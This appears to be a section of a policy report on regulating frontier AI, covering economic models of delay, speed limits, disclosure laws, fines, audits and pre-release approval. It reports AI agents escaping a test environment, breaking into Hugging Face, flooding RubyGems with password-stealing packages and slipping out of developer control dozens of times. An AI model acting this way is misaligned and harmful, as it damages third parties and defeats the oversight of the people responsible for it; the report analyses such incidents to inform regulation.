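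A ban sets x to 0 and leaves the probability at µ, so the government learns nothing about whether the technology is safe. Under full adoption, a period without harm proves that it is safe.

Suppose that the benefit b is 1, the harm d is 3, the probability µ that the technology is harmful is 0.35, and results in the second period count for 90% as much as those in the first. With full adoption, the expected value of the first period alone is slightly negative, at 1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.05, but the government learns whether the technology is harmful. If it is safe, which has a probability of 0.65, society gains 1 in the second period. If it is harmful and adoption is reversible, the government withdraws it and there is no further loss. The expected total is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.65, or about 0.54.

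| Adoption in the first period | Expected total if reversible | Expected total if irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 46% | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Full | 0.54 | −0.10 |

If adoption is irreversible, the best initial level of adoption is 46%, which lets the government learn something while limiting the loss if the news is bad. These numbers come from the payoffs in Gans's proofs, because his manuscript's formulas for the best level of adoption contain small algebraic errors.

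Suppose a government could study the technology without releasing it, and laboratory tests would detect any harm half of the time. Banning the technology for one period and adopting it only if the tests find no harm is worth 0.27. That is less than the value of full adoption when adoption is reversible, but three times the value of the best partial start when it isn't. The case for early restriction therefore depends on how much testing reveals and whether adoption is reversible.

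Laboratory research can be slow and inconclusive, as Anthropic's trial of biological risk was. Testing can also cause harm, as it did when other companies' computers were breached.

Governments can reduce the harm, d, as well as study it, for example by paying for better cyber-security. If d falls from 3 to 2 in the example, adoption in the first period is worth 0.3 even if nobody learns from it. Gans concludes that when society learns through use, reducing the harm is a substitute for adopting early to learn about it. When society learns from laboratory research and adoption is irreversible, reducing the harm makes earlier adoption more attractive.

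### More research on a harmful design

Learning through use also affects which technology deserves more research. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans assumes that society can discover whether either of two AI designs is harmful only by adopting it. He shows that a government may want researchers to move toward a design once it proves harmful, rather than away from it as one would usually expect.

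Suppose each successful round of research adds 10 units to a design's output, and a harmful design does 15 units of harm to society. Design A has had one success, and its use has shown that it is harmful. It produces 10 units and does 15 units of harm, so society should stop using it. A second success would raise its output to 20, and society would then gain a net 5 units from using it despite the harm.

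B has had no success yet. One success would bring its output to 10, but B might be harmful. If the probability of harm is 0.4, B's expected value after a success is 10 − 0.4 × 15, or 4. This is less than the 5 from improving A, so the government should put more than half of the researchers on A. If the probability is 0.2, B's expected value is 7, and B should get more than half.

Gans calls this doubling down. It weakens the case for a government always spreading research across rival designs to avoid lock-in. But the market still draws too many researchers into a leading design, because each considers their own chance of success and ignores how joining affects everyone else's.

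The argument also depends on harm staying the same as the technology improves. If A's harm doubled along with its output, the second success would produce output of 20 and harm of 30, and more research would make matters worse. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this kind of scaling. For AI, that assumption seems more realistic for misuse, because a model that is more useful to a chemist is probably more useful to a poisoner. Doubling down makes more sense when the harm is fairly fixed, such as the disruption of moving an office to a new system.

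### Bans, taxes and liability

Gans uses the same model to rank four ways of dealing with a design that has proved harmful. A ban on further research ranks last because firms continue to use A, at a loss to society of 5, and nobody is allowed to improve it. A ban on adoption prevents that loss but removes any reason to develop the version that would be worth 5.

A tax of 15 does at least as well as an adoption ban. Firms abandon A while it produces 10, but they would pay the tax and use A if it produced 20, so developers still have a reason to improve it.

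Liability does at least as well as the tax because it also affects decisions about B. Gans assumes that a government can tax only a harm it has proved, so the tax doesn't apply to B. But a firm that expects to pay for any harm will take the risk into account before anyone has proved the harm. If the probability of harm is 0.4 and the firm can cover the full cost, it expects to pay 6. If B produces only 10 and the firm has nothing else to pay with, it expects to pay 4 and takes too little account of the harm. Gans finds that liability still does at least as well as the tax under this limit.

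The ranking applies when the harm is serious but a better technology could outweigh it. If the harm in the example exceeded 20, society should never use a design known to be harmful, and the case for a ban would be stronger. Gans also calls liability after the event a "relatively optimistic practical assumption" and suggests this is one reason bans are easier to impose. Liability requires a court to connect the harm to a firm that can pay, which would be hardest after a catastrophe. In the earlier example of a $20 billion accident, the developer expected to pay only $1 billion.

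### A limit on speed

Developers usually know more about their models than regulators do. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) examines what a government can do if it doesn't know what a developer has learned, or whether the developer could have learned anything. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy that protects society best in the worst case, when the developer's hidden information is as unhelpful as possible.

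A tax at a constant rate can fail badly here. Suppose each step in a technology's development is worth 10 units to both the developer and society if it is safe. If it is harmful, society loses 30 and the developer loses 10. With a tax of 5 per step, the developer stops when the probability of harm reaches 25%, as society would want. At the next step, no accident has happened and the probability of harm has fallen to 20%, but society's possible loss has risen to 100 while the developer's is still 10. The developer continues because it still expects to make 1 unit after tax, but society expects to lose 12.

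Koh and Sanguanmoo use the term "weak optimism" for good news that is enough to keep the developer going but would not satisfy the regulator. They show that a fixed fee combined with a hard limit on development gives the best guarantee. Below the limit, the developer pays nothing extra for continuing, so the fee does not distort its response to its own discoveries. At the limit, it must stop, however optimistic it is. If the regulator learns too, it should move the limit as its beliefs change.

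In that model, learning comes only from developing the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, add learning from the passage of time. Scaling up a technology reveals some of its effects but can't be undone, while waiting reveals others but delays the benefits. Some harms become visible only with both scale and time, such as a side effect that appears after many people have used a technology for several years.

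One model includes an adaptive speed limit, which sets a maximum scale for each period and changes as the regulator learns. Scale can mean how far a developer has taken the technology or how widely people use it. To set the limit, the regulator works out what path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. The developer may scale up more slowly than this path allows, but not faster.

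In an invented example, a technology at full scale earns society 100 a year if it is safe and costs society 300 a year if it is harmful. The probability of harm is 20%, nobody can reduce the scale once it has grown, and only two years matter. If the technology is harmful, a year without any use has a 30% chance of revealing the harm, and a year at one tenth of full scale has a 60% chance. In the second year, use expands to full scale unless the harm has come to light. The developer gets all the gains but bears only a third of the losses.

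| Scale in the first year | Society's expected total | Developer's expected total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 66 |
| One tenth | 54.4 | 76.8 |
| Full | 40 | 120 |

Of these options, the regulator should choose one tenth of full scale. The developer would prefer full scale, so the regulator has to impose a limit. Suppose a private test convinces the developer that the probability of harm is really 90%. The developer expects to lose money at any scale, so it doesn't release the technology, and society avoids a loss that the regulator could not have foreseen.

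Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem generalises this. An adaptive speed limit leaves society at least as well off on average as if the regulator had controlled the pace itself, whatever the developer has learned in private and whichever of the allowed risk-loving preferences it has. No other policy in their model offers a better worst-case guarantee. The proof relies on the developer being more willing to take risks than society, so when the developer wants to slow down, society benefits from letting it.

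The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to its policy. If the technology can have only a finite number of levels, then among the policies with the best guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator never has reason to replace. In the example, the policy requires the regulator to raise the limit after a good first year and leave it unchanged after a bad one, which is what the regulator will want to do at that point.

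The results also hold if the extra time lets society make a harmful technology safe, for instance through safety research or new laws. This matters for AI because people often argue for going slowly to buy time for such work.

However, the guarantee is only relative to what the regulator could have achieved using its own knowledge, so a badly informed regulator is guaranteed only to do as well as a badly informed planner would. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator can observe and control the relevant scale and knows how much society would gain or lose. They leave open where to set the limit on scale, who should decide it and how to enforce it.

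They also don't claim that AI needs a speed limit now. In June 2026 they judged that the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and further scaling had taught people a great deal. The breaches of other companies' computers during AI testing make that judgement harder to accept without qualification.

### Which assumptions fit AI

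Acemoglu and Lensman favour delay because, in their model, information arrives over time whether or not anyone uses the technology, and some uses can't be reversed. Gans often favours earlier adoption because his model assumes the information comes from use, but his conclusion changes when adoption can't be reversed. Both views could be right about different harms.

Widespread use is a bad way to find out whether a model helps people make biological weapons, because the discovery could come from a catastrophe. Laboratory tests are better, even when their results are unclear. Use is a much better way to learn about harms that depend on habits and institutions, such as staff losing the ability to check an agent's decisions. A trial in a few firms could reveal that problem while they still employ people who know the work.

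Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2026 model fits AI best because it includes both kinds of learning and allows them to interact. It is also the hardest to turn into a number, because a government would need a measure of scale that rises with danger. The number of users would be a poor measure for an AI model that one person could use to do great harm.

Waiting produces little knowledge unless someone uses the time to do research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that learning before further development is best if research stays equally productive and its lessons apply to later models, and that waiting for stronger models is worthwhile only if they make research more productive and early knowledge would have become less useful by then.

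Irreversibility matters in all of this work, but some AI decisions are easier to reverse than others. A brief trial of a model on its developer's own servers may be close to Gans's reversible case, while publishing a model's weights or dismissing experienced staff is much closer to the irreversible one. The theory supports stricter early rules for these harder-to-reverse decisions than for ordinary access to a hosted model.

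### Foreign rivals, lobbying and weak regulators

All of these models assume a single government with no foreign rivals, which may make delay look more effective than it is. If other countries don't delay, a government that holds back its own firms gives up some benefits and may still suffer harm that crosses borders. But it can also learn from what happens abroad without taking the same risks at home. Gans points out that such spillovers usually lead to too little learning, because each country has a reason to let others go first.

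Lobbying could strengthen the case for acting early. A regulator in these models can tighten a rule later as easily as now, but a real one may by then face an industry lobbying to keep its practices. Lobbyists can also influence early rules, and companies that have adapted to a restriction may want to keep it as a barrier to competitors. The ban in Acemoglu and Lensman's sandbox ends on a set date, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's limit rises with good news, but real rules can outlast their purpose, as those protecting Britain's coal wagons did.

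Learning through use is a particular problem when regulators are weak, because somebody must act once the harm appears. Suppose that, in Gans's example, the government can withdraw a harmful technology only with probability r. Full adoption is then worth 0.535 − 0.63(1 − r), which exceeds the 0.27 value of a year of laboratory testing only if r is above about 58%. A government that doubts its ability to remove an established technology should treat adoption as partly irreversible, even if withdrawal is technically simple.

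A weak regulator also makes early rules less useful. It may ban the wrong uses or set a speed limit based on poor information, and it may not notice when a developer exceeds that limit. Expertise helps under either approach. A regulator that can test models itself can relax an early rule sooner if the results are good, and can respond faster if harm appears after release.

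## Disclosure duties, independent audits and fines

A government that knows less than the developers it regulates can start by making them put their plans in writing. Under recent frontier AI laws, a developer must publish a plan for managing severe risks and report certain accidents to the state. If an official, an auditor or an employee finds that the developer broke its plan or hid an accident, an authority can seek a fine. The threat of a fine does little to deter a developer that expects nobody to check.

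### Four laws compared

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new model before its release, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks they find in using models internally.

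New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Its final version borrows some of California's key definitions but cuts the time for reporting an incident from 15 days to 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also requires an annual independent audit.

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models and places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes such risk when training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A voluntary code of practice describes how developers can comply and includes reporting deadlines that the Act does not specify.

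| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | Large developers, defined much as in California | Frontier developers; most duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; extra duties for systemic risk |
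| What they publish | Risk framework; report on each new model | Risk framework; report on each new model | Risk framework; report on each new model; audit summary and redacted audit report | Summary of training content; risk frameworks and model reports go to the Commission under the code |
| What they report, and when | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent; internal risk summaries every three months | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Serious incidents "without undue delay"; within 2 to 15 days under the code |
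| Who checks | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general enforces | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general enforces | Independent auditor; attorney general enforces | The Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents and test models |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
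| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

New York's office will have broader powers than California's. According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, New York's office will register developers, issue regulations and charge developers fees to pay for oversight.

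Under SB 53, developers decide much of what their frameworks contain. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the law sets no particular standard for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. But once a large developer has published its framework, it must follow it, and it can be fined under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* if it doesn't.

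This gives developers a reason to promise less, because a pledge to take "appropriate measures" is harder to break than a pledge to pause training at a stated level of capability, which is easy to check. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, although it gave other reasons and nothing indicates that the law played a part. Illinois will at least make weakened pledges visible by requiring a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

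### Which accidents developers must report

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the incident. LawAI, a research institute, explains why in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* and its accompanying recommendations for California. Under SB 53, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another reportable category is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means at least $1 billion in damage or about 50 deaths or serious injuries. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

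Illinois also requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. A 72-hour deadline is no improvement on 15 days for events that developers don't have to report.

The European definition has a similar gap. It was written for AI systems with a particular use, and it covers deaths, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, so a computer break-in might not qualify. The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither is legally binding. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. But as LawAI notes, it did not report an incident two months earlier in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried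 to steal passwords.

Internal models are another difficulty, because the AI Act applies mainly to models placed on the EU market. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The AI Office had clearer grounds to require a report because a model that OpenAI released that month also took part. An attack that involved only unreleased models might go unreported.

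LawAI recommends that California require developers to report certain observable events, including an autonomous cyberattack and a model's escape from its developer's controls, whether or not they cause harm. It also recommends requiring developers to have reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, because otherwise a company that monitors its models poorly has less to report than a careful one. Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the state's definition of a reportable incident.

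Even with a clear definition, a developer may expect to lose more by reporting an incident than by staying silent. Suppose reporting would lead to $100 million in lawsuits and lost sales. If the developer hides the incident and is found out, it loses $150 million and pays a $1 million fine. With a 20% chance of discovery, hiding costs $30.2 million on average, so the developer hides it. Reporting would be cheaper only if the chance of discovery exceeded 66%.

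Governments could also make reporting less costly. LawAI suggests a safe harbour like the one in aviation, which shields people from sanctions if they report. In the example, the developer would report if the safe harbour cut the cost of reporting to $25 million. But shielding developers from sanctions for the accident itself would also weaken their reason to prevent it, so a safe harbour makes most sense for near misses, where nobody has suffered a loss.

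### Employees as a source of information

Employees often know about a broken promise long before officials do. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who disclose catastrophic risks or violations of the law. These employees can sue on their own behalf, but only the attorney general can enforce the rest of the act. Large developers must also provide a way to report anonymously and, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025), keep the person who reported informed.

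The whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier draft also covered contractors, but legislators removed them. An engineer who comes across an alarming log while working on something else may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects reports of illegal conduct, but much of what might worry an AI engineer is legal.

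The number of protected people matters because each is another chance of discovery. If n people know about a violation and each independently reports it with probability r, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − r)^n

If r is 2%, the chance of discovery is 10% with five people and 64% with fifty. In practice, colleagues influence one another, so a company where people fear speaking up could have fifty witnesses and no reports.

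Illinois also protects certain employees and requires anonymous reporting channels. The EU's general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. New York's labour law protects employees in any industry who report legal violations or a substantial danger to public health or safety.

### How large the fines are

Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $47 billion in May 2026, or about $89,000 a minute. California's maximum fine of $1 million was equal to about 11 minutes of revenue at that rate. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, which covers an amended version of the company's share-offering filing, put third-quarter revenue at $16.96 billion, which reduces the equivalent to just under eight minutes. Illinois can also charge a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file a required disclosure statement, and each daily charge equals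 about half a second of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

Legislators considered larger fines. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original RAISE Act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. California legislators cut the maximum fine in their bill from $10 million to $1 million. Even a $30 million fine would have been less than four hours of Anthropic's revenue.

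The maximum European fine rises with a company's revenue, but a year later, because the Commission bases it on the previous year's turnover. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* puts the company's 2025 revenue at $4.59 billion, so a fine in 2026 could reach about $138 million. If revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026 only matches the third, the year's total will be about $50.2 billion, and a fine in 2027 could reach $1.5 billion, eleven times as much.

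In the earlier example, a developer skipped four weeks of safety testing because the costs exceeded its gains by $80 million. If it had promised the tests in its framework, skipping them would be a violation. California's fine can't offset the $80 million even if the state catches every violation. A $138 million fine would offset it if the developer thinks the chance of paying in full is above 58%, and a $1.5 billion fine would do so at just over 5%.

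Those percentages apply only if the regulator imposes the maximum fine, which a company might reasonably doubt for a first offence. But the American figures are per violation, so a developer that hid 80 reportable incidents could face $80 million in fines in California, though the narrow definition of an incident makes such a total unlikely.

### Publicity and the chance of being caught

Getting caught can cost a developer far more than the fine. Around 250 of Anthropic's customers each spent at least $10 million with it over twelve months, according to its amended filing. Losing one of them for a year would cost at least ten times California's maximum fine. Investors could also react. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that the market was expected to value the company at more than $1 trillion, and a 0.1% fall from $1 trillion would be $1 billion.

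If p is the chance of discovery, F is the fine and R is all the other losses that follow discovery, the expected cost of a violation is p(F + R). Suppose that F is $1 million, R is $500 million and p is 5%. The expected cost is then about $25 million. Doubling the fine adds $50,000. Raising p to 20% adds about $75 million and brings the total to about $100 million, which is more than the $80 million the developer saved by skipping the tests. A state that can't raise its fines could therefore deter more violations by spending money on inspectors.

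Anthropic treats reputation as a business risk. In its prospectus, quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), the company warns that government restrictions could cause "significant reputational harm" among customers, employees and investors. However, companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

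Anthropic's revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, even though it disclosed during the third that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Rapid growth in demand could have masked the loss of some customers, but most evidently stayed. R may therefore be much smaller than $500 million for a violation that customers consider a technicality or that every large developer has committed.

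Public pressure on developers also depends on the public learning about incidents. CalMatters (2025) reports that nobody can obtain California's incident reports through a public-records request. The state will publish annual summaries from January 2027, but ZwillGen notes that these will contain only anonymised totals. Customers can't use totals to identify and avoid a careless developer. A full account of how a model escaped could help someone repeat it, which is a good reason to keep some details private, but a state could usually name the developer and the type of incident without revealing how it was done.

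The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, which is a stronger threat than fines or publicity. At third-quarter rates, Anthropic earned about $184 million a day. If we assume a fifth of that came from the EU, a month without EU sales would cost the company about $1.1 billion. Such an order would also hurt European businesses that use the model, so the Commission might be reluctant to issue one.

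### Private regulators under government licence

All these laws depend on someone being competent to check compliance. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a way to create that competence. A government would set required results, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy oversight from one of them. The regulators would choose their own methods and compete for customers, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the results.

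Hadfield and Clark think governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI and can't update them quickly enough. Developers who regulate themselves have the expertise, but the public has no control over how they do it. A private regulator could hire specialists at market salaries and would profit from inventing a cheaper or more accurate test. Developers would also benefit, and Clark has a stake in the proposal because his own company would be a customer.

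The scheme works best for results that a government can count. Car accidents, for example, happen often enough for a regulator to compare manufacturers' accident rates. There is no such rate for an AI catastrophe that has never happened, and withdrawing a licence after one would do little to remedy the harm. Governments would have to use a substitute measure, such as how often a model gives useful answers to testers who pretend to be building a weapon. Private regulators might then learn to improve the test score without reducing the danger.

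### Paying regulators for what they catch

A government could pay private regulators a bounty for every unsafe developer they catch. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) examine this idea in *Both Eyes Open*, using a model in which companies and regulators copy whichever strategies earn the most. Regulators can pay for careful checks or do cheaper, less careful ones. Some companies are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others take risks only when their regulator is careless. This last group makes the bounty scheme fail, because these companies act safely under a careful regulator, who then earns no bounty for checking them.

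In a hypothetical market, a careful audit costs $2 million more than a cursory one, and an auditor earns a $10 million bounty for catching an unsafe company. Every company adapts to its auditor, so companies are safe under careful auditors and unsafe under cursory ones, who catch them 30% of the time. A cursory auditor then expects to earn $3 million in bounties per audit, while a careful auditor earns none and spends an extra $2 million, so careful auditors go out of business or become cursory.

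Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays the regulator unless it finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have detected. If the payment is $10 million, the careful auditor in the example keeps $8 million after its extra costs. The cursory auditor expects only $3 million if the government discovers every missed case, so being careful is more profitable.

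But the government rarely discovers every missed case. If the chance that it discovers one is v, the cursory auditor expects to make 10 − 7v million dollars, and the careful auditor does better only if v is above about 29%. Private auditors therefore can't fully replace public expertise, because the state still needs enough investigators to find a fair share of the failures that auditors miss.

### When auditors compete by being lenient

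Illinois will require developers to hire their own auditors starting in 2028, unless federal law overrides the requirement first. National Law Review reports that the auditors must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts. But an auditor that wants its contract renewed has a financial reason to please the developer, even if it owns no shares in the company, and a developer that dislikes one auditor's findings can look for a more agreeable one.

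Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a remedy for this problem in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Industrial plants in Gujarat, India, had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the experiment assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

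Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant had met the standard, and the plants themselves reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show exactly how much each change contributed, but it is much stronger evidence than a theoretical model because it observed how real auditors and companies behaved.

AI audits would be harder to check by repeating them, because two experts can honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous, whereas two technicians who measure emissions from the same chimney should get similar results. There are also few frontier developers and few people qualified to audit them. If only two firms can do the job, assigning one at random offers little protection, and a government may hesitate to withdraw either firm's licence.

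Qualified people also move between regulators, researchers and developers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, lists where its contributors went afterwards. One writer now works for the California office that receives incident reports, another works for Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge, but an auditor who might want a job at a developer next year is not entirely independent of it. Requiring auditors to wait before joining a company they had audited would help, but it would also make audit work less attractive.

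Under the Illinois act, auditors must assess whether a developer substantially complies with the law and whether its internal controls work. They judge the developer against a framework it wrote itself, so a company that made weak commitments could still receive a clean audit by meeting them.

According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits, but only from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final version left the requirement out. Waiting for enough auditors is circular, since few people will set up an auditing business until a law or a large customer creates demand for one.

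### What SB 813 and AB 1405 adopt from the idea

Two other California bills take up parts of Hadfield and Clark's proposal. The 2025 text of SB 813 would let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and revoke the designation of any that lost its independence or failed to follow its approved plan. Certification would be voluntary and would give developers some protection in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage.

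This differs from a full regulatory market because no developer has to buy oversight. In the accounting rule, legal protection is a reward for certification, so it belongs in V. But a developer can get the same reward with fewer safeguards by choosing a lenient certifier. It would then pay less for an accident without having made one less likely. The proposal therefore relies heavily on the attorney general's ability to recognise a bad certifier before an accident happens.

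The 2025 text of AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol in a public register before carrying out certain audits, and would create a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. The state would supervise private auditors under the bill, but the bill doesn't set safety targets for them or require frontier developers to hire one. A register could help buyers avoid auditors with a bad record. It would do less about lenient auditors whose clients are happy with their work and so have no reason to complain.

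### Enforcement so far

California's first large case against a frontier developer over these risks relies on older laws. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging unfair competition and public nuisance. The state does not appear to have collected any penalties under SB 53 yet.

According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), California alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more often than it had told the public. The state also accuses the company of stonewalling the investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

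If the state's account of the 80 cases is right, it supports giving authorities the power to investigate. Bonta's office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information. California's emergency office has no comparable power under SB 53. LawAI points out that the office can't require a technical investigation or even a follow-up report.

The total penalty in California's lawsuit against OpenAI would depend on how the court counts violations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. Courts can also count every misleading statement as a violation, which could make the total much larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302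 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

The other remedies could affect OpenAI more. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up any profits from the practices at issue. Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. Other developers may decide to be more careful with their models or with what they publish.

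The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents happened, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their safety practices. The Commission also wants to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The AI Act allows a fine of up to 3% of turnover for a misleading answer to a formal information request. In California, a false statement about catastrophic risk can carry a $1 million penalty. The European fine therefore gives developers a much stronger reason to be truthful, provided the Commission can detect misleading answers.

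Singer and colleagues find that California still has basic decisions to make about SB 53, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. They expect these choices to influence how the state manages AI risk for years, so a disclosure law can itself entrench practices. If the state accepts vague frameworks at first, developers and officials will get used to them.

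### The objection that developers mark their own work

Critics argue that these laws trust developers too much. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, says that the most demanding European duties rest on developers' own declarations. It calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, makes a similar complaint about California's law in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The group expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

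Even whether a law applies can depend on a developer's declaration, because regulators have to ask the developer how much computing power it used. LawAI notes that public information doesn't establish whether the main model in the Hugging Face attack passed the 10^26 threshold.

Singer and colleagues defend the approach because developers have much of the expertise and rules written too early could entrench bad practices. They describe SB 53 as a way to trust companies to manage risk while letting government verify their claims. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), also considers mandatory transparency the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to let developers propose their own safeguards, but a weaker one for taking their word that the safeguards work. Singer and colleagues agree that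 California needs better ways to evaluate models and must get enough information about serious incidents.

Declarations still have some value without routine inspection. A company that has published a plan can't easily claim later that it never considered the risk. A false statement also gives an employee something definite to report, so a company that makes one still risks a penalty.

A regulator could verify a great deal without repeating all of a developer's work. Suppose a company reports 100 test results, five of them falsified. An inspector who reruns 20 of the tests, chosen at random, has a 68% chance of picking at least one of the false results. The company would have to weigh that chance before falsifying anything. But reruns can't reveal a test that the company avoided because it feared the result. To find such omissions, the inspector would need access to internal records or an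 employee willing to explain what was missing.

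## Approval before release and limits on the pace of development

Disclosure and audit laws let a developer decide when to release a model, but an approval rule requires it to first convince a regulator or another outside assessor that the model is safe enough, as drug companies must do for new medicines. Pacing rules apply earlier and limit how fast a developer may build more capable models.

Requiring approval before release lowers the cost of caution because the requirement applies to rivals too. In the earlier example, a rule that bound every developer cut the cost of four weeks of testing from $120 million to $50 million. If all developers wait equally long, they also keep their leads, so a developer that is six weeks ahead still reaches customers six weeks before its rival. This benefit shrinks if some reviews take much longer than others, or if customers can turn to foreign companies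 that the rule doesn't cover.

*Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of a scheme in which developers test for dangerous capabilities, stop work if they find them, and resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds. The loosest version relies on public pressure. In another, developers agree among themselves to pause. In a third, they agree to pause if a shared auditor fails any of their models, and in the fourth, the law requires them to test and pause. Only the legal requirement binds developers that refuse to join, whose continued work would put those that pause at a competitive disadvantage.

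### How a gate works

An approval requirement needs a rule for which models it covers. Training computation is a common choice because developers can estimate it in advance and nobody has to judge what the model can do. Few developers would have to apply. Carnegie Endowment (2025), which proposed preemptive regulation of frontier risks, put the number of US firms building frontier systems at five to ten.

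Before releasing a model, the developer submits evidence, and an assessor examines it. The assessor could be a licensed private organisation or a public body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. A decision-maker then approves the model, refuses it, or approves it with conditions, such as restricting its most dangerous functions to selected customers. The developer also needs a way to appeal. Without one, officials could block a model for political reasons and nobody could overrule them.

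The rules for deciding on a release can make pre-release review very weak. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the review would constrain developers only as much as CAISI's capacity allowed.

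The deadline would matter even if the agency could refuse a model. Suppose the developer's rivals all run the four weeks of tests, so that running them has a net cost to the developer of $10 million. If the agency finishes one review in ten on time, a developer that skips the tests has a 90% chance of avoiding refusal. To deter skipping, a refusal would have to cost the developer $90 million on top of the tests, equivalent to more than three weeks of extra delay at $25 million a week. If the agency finishes nine reviews in ten on time, an extra $1.1 million is enough.

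### Safety cases

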